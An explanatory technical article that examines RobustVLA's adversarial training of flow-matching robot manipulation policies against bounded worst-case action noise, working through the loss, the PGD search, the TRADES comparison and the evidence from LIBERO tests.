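# Adversarial training against worst-case action noise in robot policies

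## How a flow-matching robot policy produces actions

A robot policy is a program that turns sensor readings into motor commands. Many current policies for manipulation (picking up bowls, opening drawers, folding towels) are neural networks trained on recordings of people doing the task by operating a robot remotely. Such a network can succeed almost every time under the conditions in its recordings but fail when something like a worn joint or a badly calibrated motor makes the arm move slightly differently from the command.

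*RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes training against worst-case action noise. During training, the method searches for the small change to a recorded action that the network fits worst, then trains the network on both the changed action and the original. The paper describes this as adversarial training, as label smoothing and as a penalty on outliers. All three descriptions are claims about the flow-matching loss.

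### Policies that copy demonstrations

Imitation learning trains a policy on examples of a task done well, without any reward signal. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, is supervised learning. The input is the sensor readings at one moment of a demonstration, the label is the action the demonstrator took, and training adjusts the network until its outputs match the labels. The dataset is fixed and the network never acts during training, so the data doesn't show where the network's own actions would have led.

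A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy of this kind that starts as a vision-language model, a network trained on large amounts of images and text. It is then trained on robot demonstrations to map camera images and a written instruction to motor actions.

Guo and colleagues do most of their work on a VLA called π0. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, built it by adding 300 million new weights, the "action expert", to an existing vision-language model of 3 billion. The policy takes two or three camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint angles, and outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of actions produced all at once, here 50. Arms that take 20 commands a second execute 16 of these before requesting a new chunk, so they make a request every 0.8 seconds. Robots that take 50 commands a second execute 25, so they make one every 0.5 seconds. Black and colleagues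 tried blending overlapping chunks, but this made the policy worse. Between requests, the policy runs open-loop, meaning that new camera images do not influence the commands. If a motor misexecutes an early command in a chunk, the policy therefore cannot respond until the next request.

The other common design outputs actions as tokens, as a language model outputs words. *OpenVLA* (2024) presents a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 970,000 demonstrations. Each action is a list of seven numbers that specify how the robot's hand should move. OpenVLA divides each number's range, from the 1st to the 99th percentile of the training data, into 256 equal bins and assigns each bin a token in the language model's vocabulary. Training uses cross-entropy, the usual next-token loss. If a number ranges from −1 to 1, a bin is about 0.008 wide, and any change to a demonstrated action that stays inside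 the bin has no effect on training. A change that crosses into the neighbouring bin gives the network a different correct answer, and plain cross-entropy does not account for the two bins being neighbours.

Both designs remain in use. *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026) lists continuous outputs (diffusion or flow matching) and discrete tokens as the usual choices, and uses flow matching for its own model. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes a later variant of OpenVLA that outputs continuous actions instead of discrete tokens.

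### Flow matching

A flow-matching policy learns to turn random noise into actions, so different starting noise can produce different actions. This helps when demonstrators do the same task differently. Suppose half of them reach around a cup on the left and half on the right. If a network outputs the action directly and is trained with a squared loss against the demonstrations, the loss is lowest at the mean of the two paths, which goes through the cup.

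Training goes like this. Take a demonstrated chunk *a* together with its observation *o* (the images, instruction and joint angles). Draw Gaussian noise *z* of the same size as *a*, and a flow time τ between 0 and 1. Mix the two:

x = τa + (1 − τ)z

At τ = 0 this is pure noise and at τ = 1 it is the demonstrated chunk. As τ increases with *a* and *z* held fixed, *x* moves from one to the other in a straight line, with velocity

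u = dx/dτ = a − z.

That is the target velocity. The network receives *x*, τ and *o*, but neither *a* nor *z*, and outputs a velocity of its own, v(x, τ, o). The function *v* is the velocity field. The residual is r = v − u, and training minimises the average squared residual

L = E‖v(x, τ, o) − (a − z)‖²

over demonstrations, noise draws and flow times. Apart from the letters, and the observation as an extra input, this is the simplest version of the method in Lipman, Havasi and colleagues (2024), in *Flow Matching Guide and Code*, who draw τ uniformly. Black and colleagues instead favour low values of τ, where *x* is mostly noise. They reason that predicting even the average action from an observation is a hard problem, and low τ is where the network has to solve it.

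In a one-dimensional example, let the demonstrated action be a = 0.40, the noise z = −0.20 and the flow time τ = 0.5. Then x = 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10, and the target is u = 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.60. If the network outputs 0.55, the residual is −0.05 and the loss is 0.0025.

At run time there is no *a*. The policy draws a fresh *z*, sets x = z, and follows the velocity field in small steps of size *h*:

x ← x + h · v(x, τ, o), τ ← τ + h.

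Black and colleagues use h = 0.1, so τ reaches 1 after ten steps, and *x* is then the action chunk. Errors in the velocity directly cause errors in the action. In the example, the correct velocity of 0.60 takes *x* from 0.10 to 0.40 over the remaining half of the flow, while a velocity of 0.55 takes it only to 0.375.

**The best velocity field is an average.** Many different pairs of *a* and *z* can produce the same *x*, and the network must give one output for all of them. Fix *x*, τ and *o*, and write ū for the average of the targets a − z over all the pairs that could have produced this *x*, weighted by how probable each is. Then the expected loss at this *x* is

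E[‖v − u‖² | x] = ‖v − ū‖² + E[‖u − ū‖² | x].

The cross term vanishes because u − ū averages to zero. The network can influence only ‖v − ū‖², so the loss is lowest when v = ū. Lipman and colleagues prove this for a wider family of losses. They also prove that, under mild conditions, the averaged field still carries the noise distribution to the data distribution, which is why the method works.

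The averaging does not bring back the cup problem, because the average depends on *x*. At τ = 0, the noisy action contains no information about left or right, so the best velocity points towards the mean of all the demonstrated actions, regardless of the noise. As τ grows, an *x* that has drifted left is much more likely to have come from a leftward demonstration, so the average shifts left and the flow ends there.

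Because of this averaging, even a perfect network has residuals. Suppose that, for the same observation, the demonstrations contain a second action, 0.20, as often as the first. The point x = 0.10 at τ = 0.5 can now also come from a = 0.20 and z = 0, with target 0.20. The original pair and this one are almost equally probable (49.5% and 50.5%, from the Gaussian density of the noise), so the best output is about 0.40. Against the original demonstration, whose target is 0.60, that output has a residual of about −0.20 and a loss of about 0.04, roughly sixteen times the loss of the imperfect network above. A large residual on a single example can therefore mean either that the network has learned badly or that people do the task in more than one way.

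Guo and colleagues and Black and colleagues both write the target as noise minus action, or z − a in the notation here. But both also describe the flow as running forward from noise to action, which requires action minus noise: starting from −0.20, a velocity of −0.60 leads to −0.80, not 0.40. This looks like a slip of notation and not an error in the method, since π0 does produce usable actions. Replacing their *u* with −u and their *v* with −v converts their formulas to the convention here. The residual changes sign and the squared loss stays the same. Mistakes are easiest to make when the demonstrated action changes. If *a* becomes a + δ, the target becomes u + δ here but u − δ in Guo and colleagues' formulas.

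### How a small error grows

If the gripper ends up a centimetre to the side of any position in the demonstrations, the camera image differs a little from everything in the training data. The policy's next action is then likely to be a little worse, which moves the arm even further from that data. Demonstrations of a task done well contain few examples of recovering from mistakes.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the standard bound for this, which comes from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell. Let *T* be the number of steps in the task, *J* the expected total cost, and *e* the probability that the policy picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Then

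J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²e.

At each of the *T* steps, the policy has a chance of about *e* of making its first mistake. After that, it may incur the maximum penalty at every remaining step, of which there are at most *T*. With 200 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, *T*²*e* is 40, so the policy could spend a fifth of the task failing. If mistakes did not compound, the expected number of mistakes would be 0.2.

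The bound assumes that each step costs between 0 and 1, and it counts every deviation from the expert, however slight, as a full error. It also covers the worst case, in which the policy never recovers from a mistake. Ross and colleagues give a bound that grows only linearly in *T* when the expert could recover from a mistake within a few steps, provided that *e* is averaged over the states that the policy itself reaches. Getting *e* low on those states normally requires running the policy and having the expert label the states it reaches, which isn't possible with a fixed dataset.

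How much of this applies to a robot VLA? Less than the frequent citations suggest, I'd-rather-not-rely-on-it territory for anything quantitative. 

The bound counts any deviation from the demonstrator as a full error, however small. With continuous actions, a policy almost never matches the demonstrator exactly, so *e* is close to 1 and the inequality holds but gives no useful limit. The quadratic growth also depends on how episodes are scored. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives a general form in which the loss of performance is at most of order R·T·e, where *R* is the largest total payoff of an episode. If every step adds to the score, *R* equals *T* and the bound grows with T². If an episode only succeeds or fails, *R* is 1 and the success rate drops by at most about T·e, or 20 percentage points in the example above.

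Researchers also dispute whether the quadratic growth is unavoidable. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without further assumptions no algorithm can beat the quadratic bound, even if it can query the expert. Foster and colleagues show that behaviour cloning can achieve linear growth if the expert is deterministic, the same network acts at every step and can represent the expert, and training uses the logarithmic loss. A VLA uses one network throughout, but human demonstrators are not deterministic and flow matching uses a squared loss, so the guarantee does not carry over directly.

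Guo and colleagues use the quadratic accumulation of errors to explain why the policies they tested coped worse with disturbed actions than with disturbed images or instructions. The mechanism is plausible, but the theorem concerns mistakes that the policy makes. Action noise is added after the policy has chosen a command, and it would push even a flawless imitator into unfamiliar states. In both cases, the policy acts poorly once the robot reaches those states. Recording demonstrations under disturbance adds such states to the data, while changing the labels on familiar observations does not.

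### Measuring success, and training for the worst case

Most of the evidence on this method comes from LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated manipulation tasks. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) designed it to study robots that learn one task after another, and robustness researchers have since used it too. Three of its four suites have ten tasks each and vary the positions of objects, the objects themselves and the goal, respectively. The fourth has a hundred tasks that mix all of these, including ten long tasks with several stages. Each task comes with 50 demonstrations recorded by people steering the simulated arm.

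The goal of a task is a list of conditions, such as "the bowl is on the plate" or "the drawer is open", and the simulation stops when all of them hold. The success rate is the share of episodes that reach this point, regardless of how close the failed episodes came or how clumsy the successful routes were. The clean success rate, measured without disturbances, is already near its ceiling. Guo and colleagues report 96.0% for π0, so a robust training method can raise it only slightly but could lower it a lot.

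A bounded perturbation is any change that stays within a fixed size limit. For an action chunk, each component of the change δ must usually lie between −ε and ε, where ε is the radius. With ε = 0.03, a demonstrated action value of 0.40 can become anything from 0.37 to 0.43.

Min-max training uses such perturbations in two nested steps. An inner search finds the permitted change that makes the current network's loss as large as possible, and an outer step adjusts the network's weights θ to make that worst loss smaller:

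min over θ of the average of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(θ, a + δ) ].

The search has to run again as the weights change, because the worst perturbation for one version of the network may not be the worst for the next. The worst perturbation here is the one that produces the highest loss *L*, which the training program can compute from a recorded demonstration. It may not be the one that most reduces the robot's chance of finishing the task, which the program cannot compute from a demonstration.

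## Worst-case action noise and how it is found

The damage from action noise depends on the size of the errors and their pattern over time. Errors in the same direction add up, while errors that change direction partly cancel.

### Random error, constant bias and worst-case noise

Random error changes from command to command. Guo and colleagues simulate everyday sensor and motor noise by adding to each component of a command a random number drawn either uniformly between −0.04 and 0.04 or from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.3. To simulate shocks and communication faults, they use rarer, larger errors, giving each component a 5% chance of jumping to an extreme value or of shifting by 1. Components range from −1 to 1, so a shift of 1 is half the range.

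Constant bias adds the same offset, 0.03 in their tests, to every component of every command, as a worn motor or a badly calibrated joint might. (They class a push on the arm from outside as a disturbance of the environment, since it doesn't act through the command.)

Suppose each command specifies a small movement of the hand and the policy sends 16 commands before it receives a new image. A bias of 0.03 in each command adds up to 0.48. Uniform errors of up to 0.04 have a standard deviation of 0.023 each, and their sum over 16 commands has a standard deviation of only about 0.09. In the simulated tests, π0 without any robust training completed 63.5% of episodes under the uniform noise and 23.0% under the bias, although the largest single error was smaller with the bias.

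Worst-case noise is the most harmful error within a size limit. It has no fixed value or distribution, so finding it requires a search. The limit here is the radius ε on each component. A chunk of 50 actions with seven numbers each has 350 components, so the permitted errors fill a 350-dimensional box. With ε = 0.03, a constant bias of 0.03 is one corner of that box. A uniform error of up to 0.04 exceeds the limit in about a quarter of the components, and the Gaussian errors exceed it in more than nine in ten.

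Guo and colleagues use worst-case noise only in training. All five kinds of action noise in their tests are random or constant, so their success rates do not measure how a policy performs against an adversary that picks the error at run time.

### The perturbed flow-matching loss

Guo and colleagues define worst-case action noise as the bounded noise that reduces the success rate most. This noise cannot be found from a fixed set of demonstrations, so they instead search for the change δ to a demonstrated action chunk that raises the flow-matching loss most.

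To write the loss down, replace *a* with a + δ and leave the starting noise *z*, the flow time τ and the observation *o* as they were. The partly noisy action becomes

x̂ = τ(a + δ) + (1 − τ)z = x + τδ,

the target velocity becomes

û = (a + δ) − z = u + δ,

and the residual becomes

r̂ = v(x + τδ, τ, o) − u − δ.

The search looks for

δ = arg max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of E‖v(x + τδ, τ, o) − u − δ‖².

So δ appears in the network's input, scaled down by τ, and in the target at full size. The camera images and the instruction do not change.

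In the running example, the demonstrated action is 0.40, and the network outputs a velocity of 0.55 where the target is 0.60, for a loss of 0.0025. Suppose a change of up to 0.03 is allowed. Assume for now that the velocity field is flat around this point, so the network still outputs 0.55 when *x* moves a little.

With δ = +0.03, the action is 0.43, *x* is 0.115 and the target is 0.63. The residual is −0.08 and the loss rises to 0.0064. With δ = −0.03, the action is 0.37, *x* is 0.085 and the target is 0.57, so the residual shrinks to −0.02 and the loss falls to 0.0004. The network already undershoots the target, and the worst change moves the target further from the network's output. In a flat field, the worst δ for each component has the opposite sign to that component's residual.

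The sign of δ in this loss (Equation 3 in the paper) differs between versions of the paper. Guo and colleagues define the target as noise minus action, which is consistent with +δ, while the convention used here requires −δ. A program gets the sign right automatically if it builds the perturbed action first and then computes the target from it, as the paper's pseudocode appears to do.

### Where in the flow the change matters most

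Real velocity fields are not flat. For a small δ, the residual is roughly

r̂ ≈ r − (1 − τJ)δ,

where *J* is the slope of the field, the rate at which the output velocity changes with *x*. The factor 1 − τJ is the amount by which the network's own response magnifies or shrinks the change.

Take a network that has memorised a single action for some observation. Wherever *x* is, such a network aims at *a*, and it has 1 − τ of flow time left to get there, so its velocity is (a − x)/(1 − τ). Shift *x* by τδ and the output changes by −τδ/(1 − τ). Meanwhile the target has moved by δ in the other direction. The new residual is

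r̂ = −τδ/(1 − τ) − δ = −δ/(1 − τ),

with size |δ|/(1 − τ). The flow should now end at a + δ but still heads for *a*, and the less time remains, the larger the velocity error that corresponds to the same miss. With δ = 0.03 the loss is 0.0009 at the start of the flow, 0.0036 halfway, 0.09 at τ = 0.9 and 9 at τ = 0.99. Averaged over uniformly drawn flow times it would be infinite. No real network gets there, since its output cannot change infinitely fast with *x*, but a network that fits one action very closely will have most of its perturbed loss near the end of the flow.

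This depends on there being only one action to fit. Suppose instead that demonstrators in the same situation choose values spread around 0.40 in a Gaussian with standard deviation *s*. The best possible field then multiplies δ by (1 − τ)/(s²τ² + (1 − τ)²). Here are the multipliers for s = 0.1 next to those of the flat field and the memorised action:

| Flow time τ | Flat field | One memorised action | Demonstrations with spread 0.1 |
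|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 10 | 5.5 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 100 | 1.0 |

Near the end of the flow, if *x* changes slightly, a network that has learned the spread of the demonstrations predicts a slightly different demonstration and moves *x* towards it, while a network that has memorised one value moves *x* back towards that value.

Guo and colleagues describe the shift in the input as enforcing Lipschitz continuity, which limits how fast the output can change with *x*. The formula supports this for the memorised action, whose field slopes steeply downwards, but it does not favour a flat field in general. The multiplier is 1 when the slope is zero and reaches zero only at a slope of 1/τ, where the output moves exactly as far as the target does.

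The paper leaves some doubt about how often training samples the late part of the flow. Its pseudocode draws τ from a Beta(1.5, 1) distribution and puts the demonstrated action at τ = 1, which would place about 15% of the draws above τ = 0.9. But π0's own training favours the noisy end, and the mirror image of the same distribution would place only about 3% of the draws above 0.9. The pseudocode also defines the target as noise minus action. Both the distribution and the target would be correct if flow time ran from action to noise. Probably the program follows π0 and the pseudocode mixes two conventions. If so, training samples the steepest part of the field much less often than the printed formula implies.

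### Projected gradient descent on an action

With 350 components, trying every corner of the box is out of the question. Guo and colleagues use projected gradient descent (PGD), which in spite of its name climbs here. For each training example, with the network's weights held fixed, it goes as follows:

1. Start from a random δ.
2. Compute the loss for the demonstrated chunk plus δ, and the gradient of that loss with respect to δ.
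3. Move δ uphill with a step size of 0.01. In the usual form of PGD for a limit on each component, every component moves by exactly 0.01 and the gradient supplies only the direction.
4. Set any component that has gone beyond ±0.03 back to ±0.03.

The program repeats steps 2 to 4 three times, and the δ it ends with is the one that training uses.

In the example with the flat field, the loss is (0.05 + δ)², which rises with δ across the whole permitted range, so the search should end at +0.03. If it starts at −0.012 and takes three steps of 0.01, it ends at 0.018, where the loss is 0.0046 compared with a maximum of 0.0064. The three steps cover 0.03, which is half the width of the permitted range. If the starting points are uniform over the range, half of them are therefore too far from +0.03 to reach it, and the search achieves on average about 73% of the possible increase in loss.

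More steps would fix this, and Guo and colleagues recommend using as many as memory and training time allow. They also trained a model with a radius of 0.06. The paper does not specify the steps for that run, but if it kept the same three steps of 0.01, the search could cross only a quarter of the permitted range.

Extra steps do not help when the search heads towards the lower of two peaks. If the network in the example outputs 0.59, the residual is −0.01 and the loss with a flat field is (0.01 + δ)². This loss peaks at both ends of the range, reaching 0.0016 at δ = +0.03 and 0.0004 at δ = −0.03. From a start at δ = −0.02, the loss increases to the left, so the search moves to −0.03 in one step and stays there, with a quarter of the maximum loss. A third of all starting points lead to this lower peak. Several restarts from different random points would usually find the higher one, but the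 pseudocode has only one start. A random start is still useful because the gradient at δ = 0 is zero for the perfectly memorised action, so a search that began at the unchanged action would never move.

The loss PGD finds is therefore a lower bound on the worst loss within the radius. A network can have a low loss on every δ the search found and a higher loss on one it missed.

The equation averages the loss over many draws of noise and flow time, then picks the worst δ. The pseudocode also departs from the equation here, because it draws one *z* and one τ per example before the search begins, although it writes the loss inside the search as an average. Using one draw or many can change which δ the search finds. Suppose that, for the same demonstrated action, one draw gives a residual of −0.05 and another gives +0.05. Searching on the first draw alone gives δ = +0.03, and searching on the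 second alone gives δ = −0.03, each with a loss of 0.0064. Averaged over both draws, the two candidates tie at 0.0034. Even a perfect network has residuals that vary with the draw, so the δ found from a single draw depends partly on the random part of the target.

Policies that output tokens need a different limit. In their version for OpenVLA, Guo and colleagues allow a changed action to stay in its original bin or move to an adjacent one, and maximise the cross-entropy loss. The bins are about 0.008 wide, so this is a much smaller change than 0.03. For a single number, it leaves three possible tokens, and the worst is the one the network gives the lowest probability.

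### Does a high loss mean a harmful action?

Guo and colleagues take their stand-in for failure from work on attacking reinforcement learning agents. An attacker usually cannot measure how much one disturbed step reduces the chance of success, so researchers assume that a well-trained agent mostly succeeds and look for the disturbance that pushes it furthest from its normal behaviour. For VLAs, demonstrations replace the well-trained agent because they show actions that tend to succeed. Guo and colleagues argue that, since the network learns these actions by flow matching, the flow-matching loss measures the quality of an action and the δ with the highest loss is the harmful one.

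It is fair to assume that the demonstrations in a dataset of completed tasks are mostly good. But this assumption covers only the recorded actions, and we can't infer from it how bad nearby actions would be. For example, a hand crossing empty space can be some way off its recorded path with no consequences.

The next inference, that a higher loss means a worse action, is weaker. In the example, 0.43 and 0.37 are equally far from the demonstrated 0.40, yet the loss is sixteen times higher at 0.43, only because the network happens to undershoot. If the gripper has to close on a handle at 0.40, it misses by the same distance either way. If there is an obstacle on the low side, 0.37 is the dangerous action, even though its loss is lower.

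The loss can still be useful when a network has fitted plenty of varied demonstrations. A high loss at a + δ then suggests that people seldom acted that way in that situation, and people avoid movements that knock things over. But LIBERO has only 50 demonstrations per task, so a given camera image will hardly ever recur exactly, and the data typically contains one action for each image. A field that fits this data closely is sharp everywhere, in open space as much as at the moment of grasping, so the loss contains little information about which deviations the task can tolerate.

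The loss also doesn't measure how errors accumulate over time. It sums squared residuals over the components of a chunk, while the arm's position depends on the sum of its movements. If a flat field fits the demonstration perfectly, a δ of +0.03 on each of 16 successive movements produces the same loss as a δ that alternates between +0.03 and −0.03, even though the first displaces the hand by 0.48 and the second causes no net displacement. The search also never puts the robot in an unfamiliar position, which is where most of the damage from action noise arises. Some reinforcement learning methods train an adversary on the outcome of whole episodes, but they need a simulator or a robot to run those episodes.

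Guo and colleagues support the stand-in with a correlation between the adversarial flow-matching loss, meaning the loss after the search for δ, and the success rate under action noise. As the loss fell from 0.0686 to 0.0240, the success rate rose from 44.5% to 53.3% (correlation coefficient −0.953, p < 0.05). They conclude that the loss is a reliable indicator of robustness to action noise.

The correlation of −0.953 was probably calculated from four models. The two success rates are those of unmodified π0 and the model trained with a radius of 0.03 in the paper's comparison of radii. That comparison includes two more models, with success rates of 51.8% (radius 0.015) and 53.2% (radius 0.06). With four models, the correlation has a p-value of 0.047, which fits the reported threshold. It would not be significant with only three.

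If those are the four models, one is at 44.5%, far from the other three, which are within 1.5 points of each other. This pattern gives a strong correlation almost regardless of the differences among the three. Even if those three had exactly the same loss, the coefficient would be about −0.99. The correlation therefore mostly reflects a single comparison between models that trained on perturbed actions and one that did not. The models that did have a lower loss on perturbed actions, which is what the training minimises, and also cope better with action noise. Some other effect of the training, rather than the lower loss, could have improved their success rates. The loss also doesn't measure how good actions are in general, since π0 has the highest adversarial loss of the four but also the highest clean success rate.

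Even a correlation over a hundred models would leave the last step of the argument untested, because the claim about δ compares different errors for the same network. One could test this claim by running a single fixed policy in simulation from the same starting positions, disturbing its commands with the δ from the search in some episodes and with other errors of equal size in the rest: random corners of the box, a constant bias, and the same δ with its sign reversed. The search would have to use the policy's own chunk as the label, because there is no demonstrated action at run time. If the δ with the highest loss caused clearly more failures than the other errors, the loss would be a usable guide to harm within the radius. Guo and colleagues' pilot study does not include this comparison.

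## Adversarial training on perturbed actions

Once the search has found a δ for a demonstrated chunk, Guo and colleagues train the network on the changed chunk and the original together. They minimise

L(θ, a) + λ · max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(θ, a + δ).

The first term is the clean loss, the ordinary flow-matching loss on the demonstrated chunk. The second is the loss on the changed chunk, weighted equally (λ = 1). The full method adds a third term, also with a weight of 1, for disturbed images and instructions.

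### One training update

Guo and colleagues fine-tune π0 for 30,000 updates on batches of 32 examples. In their pseudocode, each update goes as follows:

1. Choose one kind of input disturbance and make a disturbed copy of the observation.
2. Draw the starting noise *z* and the flow time τ, and compute the clean loss.
3. Search for δ with three PGD steps and add the loss on the changed chunk.
4. Search, again with three PGD steps, for a small change to the pixels of the disturbed observation that raises the loss most, and add that loss too.
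5. Adjust the network's weights to lower the sum.

Read literally, step 3 adds the loss from just before the last PGD step moved δ, though that may only be shorthand.

In the running example with a flat field, the residual is −0.05 on the demonstrated action and −0.08 at the worst perturbation, δ = +0.03, so raising the output lowers both losses. The slope of a squared residual is twice the residual, so the upward push on the output is 0.10 from the clean term and 0.16 from the perturbed term.

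If δ stayed at +0.03, the output would settle at 0.615, halfway between the targets of 0.60 and 0.63. But the search runs again at every update. As soon as the output exceeds 0.60, the worst δ becomes −0.03, the perturbed target becomes 0.57, and the next update lowers the output again.

### The target moves with the input

Adversarial training comes from image classification. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) uses the same min-max scheme, with PGD as the inner search, but there δ changes the image. The label stays the same, because a picture of a cat with slightly altered pixels still shows a cat, so ideally the classifier's output should not change in response to δ. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) reports better results from adding the clean loss to this worst-case loss, which helps keep accuracy on unaltered images. Guo and colleagues minimise a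 sum of the same form.

Unlike a perturbation to a classifier's input, a change to a demonstrated action changes both the network's input and its label, the target velocity. The network therefore has to adjust its output to match. In the example, if it ignored the change, as a robust classifier should, its error would grow by 0.03.

It can do so only in part. The network doesn't receive *z*, and the shifted input, x = 0.115, can also come from the unchanged action 0.40 with a starting noise of −0.17 instead of −0.20. The target is then 0.57, so at this input the clean loss is lowest at an output of 0.57 and the perturbed loss at 0.63. The two noise values are almost equally probable, so the best compromise for this δ is about 0.60, and neither loss reaches zero. This conflict arises for a classifier only where images of different classes lie within the radius of each other.

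Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Diffusion-Based Generative Model with Better Adversarial Robustness*, resolve the ambiguity the other way. They work with diffusion models, which are closely related to flow matching and train the network to predict the noise in a partly noisy image. They too shift the input and the target together, but they keep the clean image fixed and attribute the whole shift to the noise. In the robot example, their target at x = 0.115 would be 0.57, which leads back to the demonstrated 0.40, whereas Guo and colleagues' target leads to 0.43.

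The choice follows from each method's purpose. An image generator takes many steps, each starting from the previous step's output, which never quite matches the training data. Wang and colleagues want the generator to recover from its own small errors. They measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better). On ImageNet at 64×64 pixels, with five steps of DDIM, a standard sampler, adversarial training scored 43.04, while the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning scored 60.32. With ten steps, as many as π0 takes, the scores were 12.15 and 15.04. With fifty, where errors within the sampler should matter less, they were 4.67 and 5.48.

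This is decent evidence that adversarial training can help a generator of this type, but it concerns errors during generation, whereas a miscalibrated motor introduces errors afterwards. The target also matters a lot. A network that has perfectly memorised a single action already has zero loss on all of Wang and colleagues' perturbations, because its velocity points to that action from anywhere. The same network does badly on Guo and colleagues' perturbations, and does worse the later in the flow they occur.

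"Adversarial training" has a second meaning in generative modelling. *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* (2026) trains a second network alongside the generator to measure error in place of squared distance, on the grounds that squared distance treats all directions alike, whether or not they lead to realistic data. The method doesn't search for a bounded perturbation, but the same criticism applies to the box around a demonstrated action, which allows the same 0.03 in every component even if some of the resulting movements make no sense for the task.

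### The appeal to TRADES

Guo and colleagues call their sum the TRADES objective and write that it gives the optimal trade-off between robustness and accuracy. TRADES is a method for classifiers from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. Their theory covers two classes and starts from an identity:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

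The natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that a permitted change could move across the decision boundary.

Accuracy on unperturbed inputs and robustness can conflict. Zhang and colleagues describe points on a line whose labels alternate in strips as wide as the permitted change. The best classifier for unperturbed points makes no errors on them, but an adversary can push every point into a neighbouring strip, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, with or without an adversary.

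TRADES minimises a smooth stand-in for the sum of the two errors. Its first term compares the prediction with the label. Its second compares the prediction on the altered input with the prediction on the original input, and the label does not appear in it. For a velocity field, the closest equivalent would be

‖v(x, τ, o) − u‖² + λ · max over δ of ‖v(x + τδ, τ, o) − v(x, τ, o)‖².

Guo and colleagues' second term instead compares the output on the altered input with an altered target. For the flat field in the example, the TRADES-style term is zero and theirs is 0.0064. For the memorised action halfway through the flow, the TRADES-style term is 0.0009 and theirs is 0.0036. The TRADES-style term would directly penalise a steep field, which Guo and colleagues say their own term does. Theirs is closer to the mixed objective in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, except that theirs also alters the target.

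The word "optimal" is too strong even for classifiers. Zhang and colleagues prove that no tighter bound of their kind on the robust error holds for all data distributions and classifiers. They do not prove that training on their bound finds the best trade-off for a given problem, and in practice they drop one function from the bound and tune a constant to compensate. Their proof does not apply to flow matching, which has no classes or decision boundary. Keeping the clean loss in the sum is sensible because the policy would otherwise train only on perturbed actions, but this is a practical argument, and λ = 1 has no theoretical support.

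### Disturbed images and instructions

The third term of the loss is much closer to adversarial training of classifiers. It replaces the observation *o* with a disturbed version ω(o) and leaves everything else alone:

max over ω of ‖v(x, τ, ω(o)) − u‖².

Guo and colleagues keep the demonstrated action as the target, reasoning that camera noise or a synonym in the instruction changes neither the scene nor the task, so the right action is the same. They add the worst-case change of up to 8/255 per pixel on top of the chosen disturbance, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

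There are many kinds of disturbance, and each update uses only one. The method treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit, a problem named after slot machines in which a player must divide a limited number of pulls between arms with unknown payoffs. The payoff of a disturbance is the increase in loss that it causes. At update *n*, the rule chooses the disturbance with the highest value of

average payoff + √(log n / number of times chosen).

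The second part is a bonus that is larger for disturbances the program has rarely tried. Suppose the program has chosen blur 40 times and image rotation 10 times after 100 updates. Their bonuses are 0.34 and 0.68, so it chooses rotation unless the payoff of blur is more than 0.34 higher. The program rescales payoffs by their running mean and standard deviation to keep them on a comparable scale. A disturbance causes less extra loss once the network has learned to cope with it, and the program then chooses others.

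The pseudocode contradicts this by updating the bandit with the negative of the loss. A rule that picks the highest payoff would then favour the disturbances that do the least harm. The equations in the main text and the stated aim both indicate that the payoff should be the increase in loss, so the minus sign is probably a mistake, but anyone reimplementing the method from the pseudocode should check the sign.

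The bandit does not affect the choice of action noise. The only kind of action perturbation is the δ found by the search, regardless of what motor fault the robot may later have.

### Moving a token to the next bin

In the version for OpenVLA, Guo and colleagues let each number of an action move by at most one bin. If the network gives the demonstrated bin a probability of 0.90, the bin below it 0.06 and the bin above it 0.02, the clean cross-entropy loss is −log 0.90, or about 0.11. The worst permitted label is the bin above, with a loss of −log 0.02, or about 3.9. The two losses add up to about 4.0, nearly all of it from the worst permitted label.

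This version has no flow, so there is no *x* to shift. The perturbation changes the label while the images and the instruction stay the same. (The tokens for earlier numbers in the action are also inputs, and they may change too if the program feeds the changed labels back in.) Because the same input can have different labels, the network has to spread its probability among them. With λ = 1, the loss is lowest when the demonstrated bin has a probability of ½ and each neighbour has ¼, which is a form of label smoothing. If the policy then always picks its most probable token, it still picks the demonstrated bin.

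A TRADES-style term for OpenVLA would compare two predicted distributions over the 256 bins. *THAT* (2021) points out that when there are many classes, those with almost no probability account for most of the loss in this comparison. Using cross-entropy on three neighbouring bins avoids this problem.

### Does the policy learn a "noisy" distribution?

Guo and colleagues describe the training as flow matching against two distributions of actions, one clean and one adversarially perturbed. This would be accurate if δ were the same for every draw of noise and flow time. If δ were always +0.03 in every component, for example, the second term would be ordinary flow matching on a copy of the dataset with 0.03 added to every action component. The network has no input that distinguishes the two datasets, so the best field would be the one for the pooled datasets, and the policy would produce the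 original chunk about half the time and the shifted chunk otherwise.

The search does not produce such a δ. *FlowAWR* (2026) writes the best velocity in a form that makes the problem visible:

v = (â − x) / (1 − τ),

where â is the average of all the data points that could have led to *x*. For the flow to carry noise to a distribution of actions, the data points must come from the same distribution at every τ. A δ that depended on *z* would be harmless, since the noise and the action would merely be correlated. But δ also depends on τ and on the current weights. The same demonstration and the same *z* can give a + 0.03 at τ = 0.3 and a − 0.03 at τ = 0.8, and then the early and late parts of the field belong to different sets of noisy actions. No single noisy distribution corresponds to the second term.

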